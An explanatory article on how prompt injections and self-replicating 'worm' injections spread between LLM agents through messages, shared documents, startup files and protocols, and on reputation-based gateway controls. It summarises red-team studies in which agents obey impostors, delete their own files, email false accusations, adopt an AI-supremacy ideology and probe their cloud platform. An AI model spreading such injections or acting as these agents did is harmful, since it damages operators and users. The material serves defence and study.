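# How attacks spread between LLM agents, and restricting callers by reputation

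## What are agent fleets, callers and gateways?

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as mail, files, a browser or a command line. Organisations now run groups of agents that pass messages, files and tasks to one another. Such a group is a fleet when its agents share a gateway, a platform or communication channels. Attacks can spread through the same connections, so one malicious person, or one agent under an attacker's control, can cause the other agents to act harmfully.

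One proposed defence is a reputation system. It logs signs of abuse by each sender of requests, turns the log into a score, and gives senders with low scores fewer tools, a safer model or a smaller budget. *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a score for whole fleets but does not test it. The proposal is one of twenty-one research directions for the vLLM Semantic Router project, which builds software that sends each request to a suitable model.

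### Agents and how they share work

The language model is one part of an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from a group of government agencies, lists the others as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how the parts work together in a loop. The agent receives a goal, reasons over its context (the text the model is given at that moment), picks a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met.

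The important step for security is when a tool returns its result, because the result goes into the context and can influence which tool the model chooses next. A web page, log line or support ticket therefore appears in the same text as the user's instructions, and the model does not reliably distinguish the two. A prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction.

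Many agents also keep a memory that outlasts the session, which may be a searchable store of past text, a scratchpad, or summaries that the agent reloads later. Podala Narasimha points out that a single injection can then persist. An agent that saved a false instruction on Monday may still act on it on Thursday, in a conversation with someone else.

Agents hand work to each other in much the same way as they call tools, and the receiving agent gets the task as more text in its context. In many systems one agent acts as orchestrator. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* says the orchestrator delegates tasks, assigns roles and manages whatever goes wrong. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It fetches the records, writes a draft, passes the draft to a second agent for review, and sends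 the approved version to a recipient outside the organisation. Agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to communicate with tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) to communicate with each other.

The running example is an invented company with six agents, for mail, calendar, code, finance, research and support, all behind one gateway. A caller is a person, program or agent that sends a request to an agent. The company has 10,000 callers, made up of staff, customers and suppliers' software, and ten of them are malicious. The six agents are also callers when they send requests to each other, but they are not counted in the 10,000.

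### The path of one request

A gateway is software that requests and tool calls pass through and where an operator can enforce rules. For example, a supplier's clerk might ask a company's finance agent why an invoice is still unpaid and add that the money should go to a new bank account.

The request arrives with a bearer token, which the gateway uses to identify the caller. The gateway checks that the token belongs to a known key and has not expired or been revoked, and rejects the request if any check fails. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, places these checks and a rate limit before any tool logic runs.

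In production gateways, according to Chen and colleagues, the token also encodes the caller's budget and which models and tools it may use. The router then picks a model within those limits, perhaps a cheap one for a question about an invoice. It can also remove tools from the list before passing it to the model, which Chen and colleagues call "rewrite" mode. The model is unlikely to propose using a payment tool that isn't on its list.

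The model then responds with a proposed tool call, which is only text that names a tool, such as the invoice look-up, and gives its arguments. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorisation gateway, intercepts the call at this point, before it has any effect outside the model. Chen and colleagues argue that the router is the only component that has access to both the caller's identity and the proposed call before the tool runs.

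The gateway compares the call with its rules. They allow the lookup of the supplier's own invoice, so the tool runs and the result goes back into the context. On the next pass through the loop, the model proposes to change the bank details, which the clerk's role does not cover. In "block" mode the gateway refuses the call and returns an error to the model, which can then tell the clerk to contact the accounts department. A single request may go through the loop several times. Chen and colleagues cite a measurement in which agents made three to ten times as many model calls per user request as chatbots did.

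Finally, the gateway logs what happened. *OpenPort Protocol* records each outcome as an allow, a deny or a fail, with identifiers for the key and the actor behind it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, adds a trace identifier, which the gateway assigns when a task enters. The identifier stays with the task through every later agent and tool, so an investigator can rebuild the whole chain. The refused change of bank details is a security event, meaning a logged sign of possible abuse. The clerk may be a fraudster, but the supplier may also have changed banks.

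All this depends on the traffic going through the gateway. An agent with a command line and its own credentials could reach a database directly, and the gateway would log nothing. Podala Narasimha's design prevents this by giving the agent no network route to the systems it administers except through tool servers, which sit behind the gateway and hold the credentials. His paper includes worked examples but no measurements, so it doesn't show how well the design works in practice.

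### Authentication, authorisation and reputation

The token check in the clerk's story is authentication, which establishes who is calling. The refusal is authorisation, which determines what that caller may do. Neither depends on the clerk's past conduct. A caller's reputation summarises that conduct, and it can change while the caller's identity and the written rules stay the same.

People easily confuse authentication with authorisation, including when they design software. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with its own gateway, can authenticate a caller by name. But Chen and colleagues found that its rules about tools check only whether the sender is the owner, so a stranger on Telegram gets the same tools as a trusted colleague on Slack. Authorisation can also fail when a task crosses several systems. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission at one boundary does not establish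 permission at the next. For example, the right to read a document need not include the right to send it to anyone.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that an agent with valid credentials can pass an authentication check and act outside its mandate a moment later, because an injection has rewritten its goals or the model has made a mistake. A record of the agent's past behaviour could supply some of the information that the credentials lack, but a caller with a spotless history can still send a harmful request.

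A reputation is also only as reliable as the identity it is attached to. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone who captures a bearer token can use it. The gateway will then attribute the thief's conduct to the token's owner. A stricter kind of credential requires the sender to sign each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

It also matters whom the token names, because a reputation system keeps its record under that name. When an employee asks the mail agent to arrange something with the calendar agent, the calendar agent's caller could be the employee, the mail agent, or both. In *aiAuthZ*, the token of the software that runs an agent never stands for a user, and the gateway identifies the user from a separately verified message. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an "on-behalf-of" token that names both the user who delegated the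 task and the agent that carries it out. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) would also require that an outside service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific action. Reputation systems have to choose which name to use before this question is settled. In February 2026, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology was still asking for comments on how to link agents to users, in a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

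### Where an attack starts

The simplest starting point for an attack is a malicious caller, one of the ten in the example, who holds a valid token and asks an agent to do something he could not do himself. Podala Narasimha lists this adversary as the low-privilege insider. The attack works when the agent acts with its own broad rights instead of the caller's narrow ones, a flaw security engineers call the confused deputy.

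An attack can also begin with a compromised agent, whose choices the attacker already controls. The agent may have connected to a tool server that an attacker runs, or it may have been compromised before it arrived. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a downloaded model with a hidden backdoor that joins a team of agents and leaks data when triggered. The A2A protocol offers little protection here, because an agent's operator writes the "Agent Card" that describes it, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party vouches for the contents.

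Attacks that start with poisoned content cause a reputation system the most trouble. An attacker plants an instruction in a web page, a ticket or a shared document, and an honest agent reads it while working for an honest caller. If a support employee asks for a summary of the day's tickets and one ticket contains a prompt injection, any harmful tool call it triggers runs under the employee's token, and the attacker may never have sent the gateway a request.

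These cases overlap, because an agent successfully attacked through poisoned content becomes a compromised agent. Podala Narasimha assumes that after a successful injection, the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. This worst-case assumption is sensible for designing a gateway, because the gateway's rules should hold whatever the model does.

### Contagion and repetition

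An attack that starts in any of these ways can spread to further agents by contagion, in which one agent compromises the next. Ko and colleagues describe how a compromised agent sends its peers adversarial messages, and a peer that obeys them can then do the same. In the example, the mail agent reads a poisoned attachment and sends the finance agent a "payment task" that contains the attacker's instruction. The mail agent is then a relay agent, one that passes on a harmful instruction, knowingly or not.

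A caller can repeat an attack on several agents even if the agents never message each other. The caller tries the mail agent, then the support agent, then the code agent, until an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues' work was motivated by a similar case in *Agents of Chaos*, a study of live agents, where one outsider attacked several agents that had no shared memory of the earlier attempts.

A caller's record can help a gateway stop him from repeating an attack on several agents. If he uses the same token for every attempt, a refusal at the mail agent can lower his score before he reaches the support agent. This works only if the early attempts produce a security event. If an attack succeeds at the first agent without producing one, the caller's score won't have dropped when he reaches the second.

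When an attack spreads between agents, a caller's record is less closely tied to the attacker, because the harmful message comes from another agent. If the mail agent uses its own token, the events at the finance agent count against the mail agent. This is of some use because the gateway can restrict an agent that relays an attack like any other caller, but only after that agent has done something visible. If the mail agent uses an on-behalf-of token, some of the blame falls on the employee whose task it was carrying out. If the attack began with poisoned content, the person who wrote that content may have no record to lower.

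Tracing the attack back to its author is hard. Ko and colleagues argue that text loses any label marking its source once a model has processed it, and that organisations with separate logs cannot follow it across their borders. Tracing is easier for the invented company because it has a single gateway, where a trace identifier would show that the mail agent called the finance agent, though not which of forty documents in the mail agent's context prompted the call. Chen and colleagues suggest that each message between agents should carry the original caller's permissions, so that a compromised agent cannot pass on instructions with greater rights than that caller had. This would limit authority without needing a score.

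A gateway can still reduce contagion by using reputation to restrict malicious callers early, which gives them fewer chances to compromise a first agent. The restriction doesn't repair agents they have already compromised or remove any instructions they left in those agents' memories.

### Two kinds of percentage

Any such system will sometimes produce false positives, which are innocent requests the gateway flags as attacks or innocent callers it restricts. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent requests, or of innocent callers, that the gateway flags. Precision is the share of flagged callers who are malicious.

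The false-positive rate and precision have different denominators, and with so few attackers the difference is large. In the example, the false-positive rate for callers is the share of the 9,990 innocent callers that the gateway flagged, while precision is the share of flagged callers that were attackers. A gateway that flagged all 10,000 callers would catch every attacker, but its precision would be 0.1 per cent.

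## How does a harmful instruction pass from one agent to another?

A harmful instruction passes between agents when text that one agent wrote, forwarded or stored enters another agent's context and the second agent acts on it. The text can travel as a chat message or a delegated task, in a document or a file that an agent reloads each time it starts, or through a tool server. The route determines whether the transfer passes through a gateway and, if so, which identity is attached to it.

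Several of the cases below come from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six live OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a memory made of text files and an unrestricted command line. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat platform Discord. The other two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. The team wrote up eleven main cases and five more in which the planned attack failed. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen, so the cases don't measure how often they do.

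### Direct messages

An agent that gets a direct message sees a sender's name and some text, alongside everything else in its context. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the resulting weakness "flat context trust", meaning that the agent can't reliably tell whether an instruction comes from its owner, the system or anyone else in the channel. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent called Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself, and posted its source code so that the two could compare.

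In Case 8 of the study, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash by changing his display name. Ash had already refused his repeated requests for sensitive information and treated him as suspicious. The impersonation failed in the same channel, because Ash noticed that his user ID had not changed. He then opened a new private channel under the false name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own warnings. There Ash relied on the name and accepted him as the owner. It followed his instructions to delete its memory and configuration files, change its name and reassign administrative access.

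This is good evidence for keeping a caller's record outside the agent. A gateway that recorded the first refusals under the caller's user ID would still have had them when the new channel opened. Using the display name instead would have done harm, because the impostor would have inherited the owner's good record. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions, but warn that this only works on platforms with a stable ID.

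Many direct messages fail. In Case 12, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system notice on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The notice contained encoded instructions for any agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside address and spread a false story. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to post the notice. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image, and it ignored more than fourteen variations on fake administrator tags. All of these looked like attacks, but an attacker can also write instructions that look like routine office work.

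Agents can pass on warnings through the same channel. In Case 16, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later their owner reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and pointed out, unprompted, that the same person had tried the same thing on both. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests and asked the owner for guidance.

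Chen and colleagues accurately cite this as a case of one agent warning another, but the warning came after Mira had moved the file, so it could only help with the next request. The researcher contacted the two agents in parallel, so even with a shared reputation score, Doug's refusal would have protected Mira only if it had reached the gateway before Mira acted.

A warning can also be false. Case 16 inspired a later experiment, Case 11, in which a researcher posed as Ash's owner on Discord and made up an emergency about a dangerous person. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and within minutes members of the lab were asking about it. A gateway that handled Ash's email would have received a burst of similar messages from Ash, but no evidence of the impersonation unless the Discord conversation also went through it.

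### Shared documents

A shared document lets an attacker change an agent's instructions later without sending it anything new. In Case 10, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running its Discord server. The text was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. The researcher then added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. On one of these, the "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down.

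The researcher only had to ask Ash what day it was and tell it to check the constitution. Ash then sent Flux a manipulative email meant to make Flux shut down. The researcher also added a table of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it.

When other agents, including one called Jarvis, asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained the rules, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. The link led to a document that an attacker controlled, which gave the attacker a way to reach Jarvis. Shapira and colleagues describe no harmful act by Jarvis as a result, and they call the email to Flux an attempt. Chen and colleagues go further than the evidence when they describe this as a corrupted agent spreading compromise to a clean one.

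If Ash's traffic had gone through a gateway, the gateway could have logged the reminder, the visit to the web page and the removal of members, but it wouldn't have recorded the researcher's edit to the page. Ash would probably have received the bad score, because the reminder looked harmless and the removals ran under Ash's identity.

A document can carry an attack even when no agent sends a message to another. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes Håkon Måløy's attack on Microsoft Copilot for Word. The attacker hides instructions in a document as tiny white text on a white background. Copilot strips out colour and font size before processing the document, so the model gets the hidden text in the same form as the rest. When someone uses the document as a source for a new file, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them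 into that file, which can then infect the next one.

This is a self-replicating injection, a prompt injection that also makes the agent pass it on. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days, with no fix in place, but withheld the text of the attack. Joos gives no success rate. Each step also needs a person to pick an infected file as a source, so the attack spreads only as fast as people choose such files.

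As with other poisoned content, the requests come from honest employees, so a caller's reputation helps little. A gateway could scan documents for invisible text, but only before Copilot removes the formatting.

### Files that an agent loads at every start

OpenClaw agents begin each session by loading text files that hold their personality, working rules and memory. These files go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. The agents can edit the files. If an injected instruction gets into one, the agent reads it at the start of every session as one of its own rules.

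Zhang and colleagues built a self-replicating injection around these files and divided its cycle into three phases:

1. **Persistence.** An infected agent persuades another agent to copy the instructions into its startup file.
2. **Execution.** The new agent restarts, loads the file and carries out the harmful command.
3. **Propagation.** A second rule in the same file makes the agent include the instructions in its ordinary replies, where other agents read them.

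They tested five models with three ways of delivering the instructions and three kinds of harmful command, running 50 trials of each combination for a total of 2,250. The researchers scripted the first infection and left the rest to the agents. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on its target, each lasting up to eight conversational turns. All three phases succeeded in 63 per cent of trials.

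| Model | Persistence | Execution | Propagation | All three phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Agents running Kimi-K2.5 often accepted the instructions and then refused to run the command after a restart. Some of these agents still passed the instructions on. Zhang and colleagues call them "asymptomatic carriers", and a gateway that waits for a forbidden command would miss them. In a separate test with four models, restricting which shell commands the agents could run reduced execution to zero, but persistence stayed at 75 per cent and propagation at 70 per cent.

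Running the agents' tools in a sandbox stopped all three phases. The sandbox was a container whose file changes disappeared at the end of the session, so the instructions never reached the real startup file. None of the 82 valid public OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the sandbox switched on. Without the sandbox, the instructions were still in the file after five restarts in each of 90 further trials.

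Success also depended on how the instructions travelled. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the infected agent shared a link to a web page, 55 per cent when it sent the instructions as text, and 82 per cent when it recommended a skill, which is an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace. In chains of at most five hops, instructions sent as text travelled 3.0 hops on average, against 4.1 for web pages and 4.8 for skills. Text travelled less far because each model reworded it slightly, making the orders vaguer and less authoritative, while a web page or package stays the same however many agents pass it on.

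These rates probably overstate what would happen on a real platform. The agents ran on one computer and talked through a simulated channel, with no other traffic competing for their attention and no people watching who might step in. Zhang and colleagues expect real attacks to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop.

Retries raised DeepSeek-V3.2's overall rate from 54 to 78 per cent, so many targets resisted at first and complied later. An agent that refuses in a chat doesn't trigger a refused tool call, so a gateway would have to recognise the refusal in the model's text before it could count it as a security event.

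The edit to the startup file may not pass through the gateway either, if the agent makes it with a local file tool. The file's contents do, because they go to the model with later requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that routers compute a fingerprint of each system prompt, a short code that changes when the text changes, to recognise which application is calling. The same fingerprint could show that a startup file had changed. But it would raise many false alarms with OpenClaw, whose agents edit these files as part of their normal work.

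#### Why reading can be more dangerous than writing

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, argue that reading a file can be more dangerous for an agent than writing to one. Security engineers usually worry about who can write to a file, because writing alters it. But when a language model reads a file, the contents can alter what the model does next. In the attack Zha and Wang describe, untrusted text enters a file at time *t*<sub>w</sub> and has no effect until the model reads the file at *t*<sub>r</sub>. The agent then takes a high-risk action at *t*<sub>a</sub>, where *t*<sub>w</sub> < *t*<sub>r</sub> < *t*<sub>a</sub>.

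Zha and Wang analysed the source code of three agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers are still working on fixes. They found 31 files or similar stores that an agent can write to and whose contents later reach the model. Five feed into the system prompt and 26 into the user prompt, which normally holds the user's request. Agents followed planted instructions more often when these arrived in the user prompt. Zha and Wang think this is because training teaches models to treat the user prompt as commands, and because it comes last before the model answers. They report the difference only as "High" against "Lower", so its size is unknown.

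The most exposed files are lists of pending tasks that an agent checks on a schedule, which in OpenClaw is every 30 minutes by default. Once an instruction is in such a file, the next check loads it into the model's context without anyone sending a message. Zha and Wang produced chains of three hops on each framework, and another across different frameworks, with no human involvement after the first message. They also report 100 per cent compliance for two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but don't give the number of trials.

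The permissions test supports a narrower claim than the headline one. When an agent lost the right to write files, the infection no longer persisted, but the agent could still pass it on. When it lost messaging instead, the infection persisted but didn't spread. So an agent can relay an attack after only reading it, but must be able to write files for the infection to last. The test didn't compare the harm done by reading and writing.

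This is hard for a gateway to catch because every step is allowed. The agent has permission to write the file and to read it, so the log shows two approved actions and no security event. Zha and Wang's proposed defence tracks which files hold untrusted text and blocks the agent from loading them later. It also blocks high-risk actions after the agent has read untrusted material from outside. They say it stopped all their attacks on the one framework where they tried it and that ordinary work continued, but they give no figures for either.

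### Delegated tasks

An agent that receives delegated tasks is designed to carry them out. Zha and Wang used this to gain extra rights. An infected agent that could only handle files and messages sent the attacker's instructions to a second agent that could run shell commands, and the second agent carried them out with its own rights. This is the confused deputy problem with an agent as the caller. The attack worked on all three frameworks, though Zha and Wang again give no success rates.

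Harmful delegation can look much like useful cooperation. In Shapira and colleagues' Case 9, one agent, Doug, taught another, Mira, to download research papers. When the first commands failed, Doug sent workarounds and then a configuration script, which Mira tried on its own machine. The exchange was productive, but an attacker who controlled Doug could have used the same conversation to get Mira to run something harmful.

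A task can also do damage without containing a harmful instruction. In Case 4, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The agents kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. A gateway could have detected the token use, but by then the two agents were sending the messages, and the researcher didn't need to send any more.

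Agents can also start new agents. By default, OpenClaw allows one level of subagents, with five running at a time, and withholds certain tools from them. Chen and colleagues point out that a subagent inherits the parent's session context, so a prompt injection the parent has read can reach the subagent along with its task. The parent also can't limit the subagent to the tools its task needs. If each task came with a delegation token listing what it allows, a gateway could detect violations, such as a subagent assigned a web search trying to run a shell command.

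### Links between protocols

An instruction may also start in one protocol and finish in another. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from October, describes attack chains of this kind, which the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated and calls "protocol pivoting". A prompt injection enters one component, and an agent passes it on as an ordinary work request. The request may end at an MCP server that holds credentials for internal services. Because the request comes from a trusted internal component, the server may check it less strictly than outside input.

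The report also describes two software flaws. A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox let an attacker use a redirect to make the server contact internal addresses or any outside address. Google rated it 8 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale and fixed it in version 1.5.0. A flaw in Rapid7's Bulk Export MCP let an attacker insert data into a database-style query, and it scored 2.7.

The attack works by ordinary prompt injection, with more steps. The model still mistakes data for an instruction, and the two flaws are conventional bugs that a developer can patch. Antipov recommends the conventional defences of treating other agents' messages as untrusted input and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions.

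The extra steps change what the records show. A filter at the entrance checks the attacker's text once, and by the last step the request carries a trusted agent's identity. If the server then uses its own stored credentials, the internal service may log only the server's name. A trace identifier would connect these records, as long as every hop goes through the gateway.

### Do agents obey other agents more readily than people?

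Some explanations of these attacks assume that agents especially trust other agents. Zha and Wang, for example, refer to the "implicit trust" that agents place in each other's messages. Zhang and colleagues' idea of flat context trust suggests instead that a model will obey its owner, strangers and other agents about equally if it can't tell them apart.

The main success rates in *AgentWorm* show that agents often obey other agents, but not that they obey them more than they obey people, because the infected agent always delivers the attack in those tests. A fair comparison would send the same request to the same model twice, labelled once as coming from a user and once as coming from another agent.

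The live agents in Shapira and colleagues' study carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners. One agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a list of 124 email records. But the agents didn't always give in to each other. In Case 7, Ash refused to delete its whole memory file, and it kept refusing when another agent argued that losing its memory wouldn't end its identity.

Agreement from a peer can still make an agent more confident than it should be. In Case 15, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their real owner and said that someone had stolen his Discord account. Both agents rejected the claim and congratulated each other on spotting it. But both had checked it by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account, so their agreement added no evidence.

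The form of an instruction may matter more than whether its sender is an agent. GLM-5 completed the *AgentWorm* cycle in 39 per cent of trials when a peer sent the instructions as text, and in 90 per cent when the peer recommended a skill that contained them. Telling agents to distrust their peers helped only partly in a smaller test with four models. A rule that messages from others are data, not instructions, cut the success rate of attacks sent as text from 59 to 40 per cent. A stricter rule, which told agents never to edit their own startup files because of such a message, lowered it to 35 per cent.

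## How far do such attacks spread, and when do they die out?

In some tests, a self-replicating injection has reached every agent in the group. Those groups were small or simulated, though, and researchers who searched a real social network built for agents found no clear case of sustained spread. How far an attack spreads depends mostly on how many other agents a compromised agent contacts before something stops it, and on how often those contacts infect them.

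### A simulated town

In *Prompt Infection*, an early demonstration, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs and talked. One agent started with the attacker's text in place of its system prompt. The attack took 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a town of 10 and 6.3 turns in a town of 20. The number of infected agents grew almost exponentially at first, then more slowly as fewer clean agents remained.

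This result depended on the attack text manipulating the agents' memory. Before speaking, each agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for recency, relevance and importance, and a language model assigned the importance score. The attack text included a line that got the model to rate it 10 out of 10. Without that line, GPT-4o rated the text 1.94 on average, so the agents recalled more important memories instead, and the attack died out after three turns. The agents were equally susceptible in both versions, but without the line they didn't remember the instruction for long enough to spread it.

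### A self-spreading message on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and had weeks of conversation history. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5-class models, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They could post in a forum, message each other, pay each other and trade goods.

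The researchers sent one message to one agent in a test group of six. The message described a relay game in which the agent should fetch its user's private wallet data, send it back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept going round. It circulated for over twelve minutes and triggered more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' users. It stopped only when the agents reached their limits on actions.

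Six agents in a row complied, but that is too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If each agent had only a 61 per cent chance of complying, all six would still comply about one time in twenty. We also can't tell from the test how far the message would have spread among the other agents on the platform.

The platform already had a reputation system. Agents voted each other up or down, and those with low scores lost access to certain tools. This didn't stop the message, probably because the votes reflected public behaviour in the forum, while the attack spread through private messages that other agents couldn't vote on. A fixed budget that applied to every agent, whatever its score, ended the attack. In separate tests, Microsoft Research also used the voting to smear an innocent agent and used fake accounts to corroborate a false claim.

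The researchers saw some early signs of resistance in a small fraction of the platform's agents, which adopted security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

### Ideas that spread through a coding team

The most detailed study of spread so far is *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). A "mind virus" is an idea or goal that makes the agents that adopt it pass it on. The text that carries one works as a self-replicating injection, but it is openly persuasive rather than disguised as data. The researchers had the language model Kimi K2.5 write and repeatedly revise the texts, keeping the versions that spread best.

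In one of two settings, the researchers tested a team of six coding agents that shared files and took tasks from a queue. They infected one agent through its system prompt and left direct messages as its only tool. Each agent ran for 30 turns. An agent counted as infected if its final memory file contained a clear argument for the idea.

Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B took up an ideology of AI supremacy, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Agents that adopted the ideology dropped their coding tasks, often wrote files to keep it going, and discussed shutting out agents that hadn't adopted it. Seriously harmful acts were rare, though in one of 20 trials with Gemini 3 Flash, the agents went as far as probing the cloud platform they ran on.

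### Chains of agents with no shared memory

The other setting tested whether an attack could keep spreading through a large, loosely connected population. Two agents met, exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, and then lost their conversation history, so only what was in their files survived. Each newly infected agent then met fresh agents. The design copied OpenClaw, including its editable startup file.

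Here the researchers also tested texts that called on an agent to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly change how its code commits were marked, delete files from a user's home directory, or run an install script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at rates that stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. A fifth text, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku.

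The file in which an agent stored the instructions made a large difference:

| Agent passing on the attack | Transfer succeeded | Sender failed to spread it | Target didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, instructions in the startup file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, instructions in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Of the later agents, 88 per cent had put the instructions in the startup file. The others usually missed or ignored them in the next session, because the text was no longer in the system prompt. An operator who makes the startup file read-only would therefore block the attack's most reliable way of persisting between sessions. That fits the sandbox result in *AgentWorm*, where discarding changes to the file stopped the whole cycle.

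Susceptibility varied widely between models, and newer or stronger models weren't always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the researchers put the attack in its startup file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly as well, but less so when its startup file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team but was about as susceptible to this attack as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model's resistance to a harmful ideology doesn't reliably predict its resistance to a harmful task.

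Idle agents with no defined role were infected most easily. Agents with coding tasks spread the attack less, mainly because infected agents became occupied with their project files and failed to pass the instructions on. Telling agents they were on a social network also reduced the spread considerably, because they trusted the messages less.

#### What survival over 20 hops means

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action texts through chains of 20 hops, and all four were still spreading at the end. Between hops, they deleted every file except the startup file to make changes in the text easier to follow, a setup they call very artificial.

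The chain's design also makes survival easier than it would be in a real fleet. At every hop the researchers ran 20 new meetings, divided among the infected agents. If only one agent caught the attack, it got all 20 meetings in the next round. The chain ended only if all 20 failed, which would happen about once in 87 hops with a success rate of 20 per cent. If each infected agent instead met only one other agent, the chance of reaching hop 20 would be about one in 150,000, even with a success rate of 55 per cent. The test therefore shows that the text can remain contagious after 20 transfers, but provides little evidence about whether an outbreak would last that long.

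Some of the texts changed as they spread, and some of the new versions spread better than the originals. One successful change added the name of an agent that had supposedly introduced the protocol, which made it look more legitimate. Another turned an order to act immediately into a conditional suggestion.

Ideologies were less stable. Agents retold them in their own words, so the content drifted even though agents kept passing something on. For example, a text about American dominance became a document about the importance of the agents' Linux servers. Some versions kept their meaning because they included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

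#### A one-paragraph warning

The most effective defence in the study also took the least effort. The researchers added a paragraph to the startup file warning that some agents carried ideas that spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of such an idea. This stopped the action texts completely. Some of the warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to remove the instructions from its own file.

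The researchers then tried to evolve texts that could get past the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, none had spread beyond one hop. Only one version spread that far, and it did so about 5 per cent of the time.

A warning about peers' messages helped only partly in *AgentWorm*, which is a reason for caution. The warning in *Mind Viruses* is more specific: it describes the request to pass something on, which every evolved text had to include in plain terms to keep spreading. But the models and attacks also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the wording. Papadopoulos and colleagues say they can't rule out a text that gets an agent to ignore its entire system prompt, including the warning. An operator could add the warning to every agent in a fleet without keeping reputation scores.

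### Evidence from outside these tests

Moltbook, the social network for agents, is the obvious place to look for a real outbreak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts made there up to 18 March 2026. They removed one large spam campaign, filtered the rest by keywords and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the posts that were left. About 2,000 posts, from about 400 authors, seemed to be attempts to start something that would spread.

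None of these attacks clearly succeeded. In the most prominent case, a post asked agents to write in a particular forum and to copy the request into their future posts. Seven accounts, which posted in sync and probably belonged to one person, produced most of the traffic. Some other agents followed the instructions, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, though people may have helped spread it. The keyword search looked for explicit language, so it could have missed a subtler attack.

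The researchers also built a private copy of Moltbook and tried to evolve posts that would spread there. Their posts infected a first agent, but that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect a second. Only a hybrid attack got further. Its install script overwrote the startup file directly, so the agent didn't need to copy anything accurately. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash passed it on about 60 per cent of the time over one hop, and agents running GPT-5.4 about 5 per cent.

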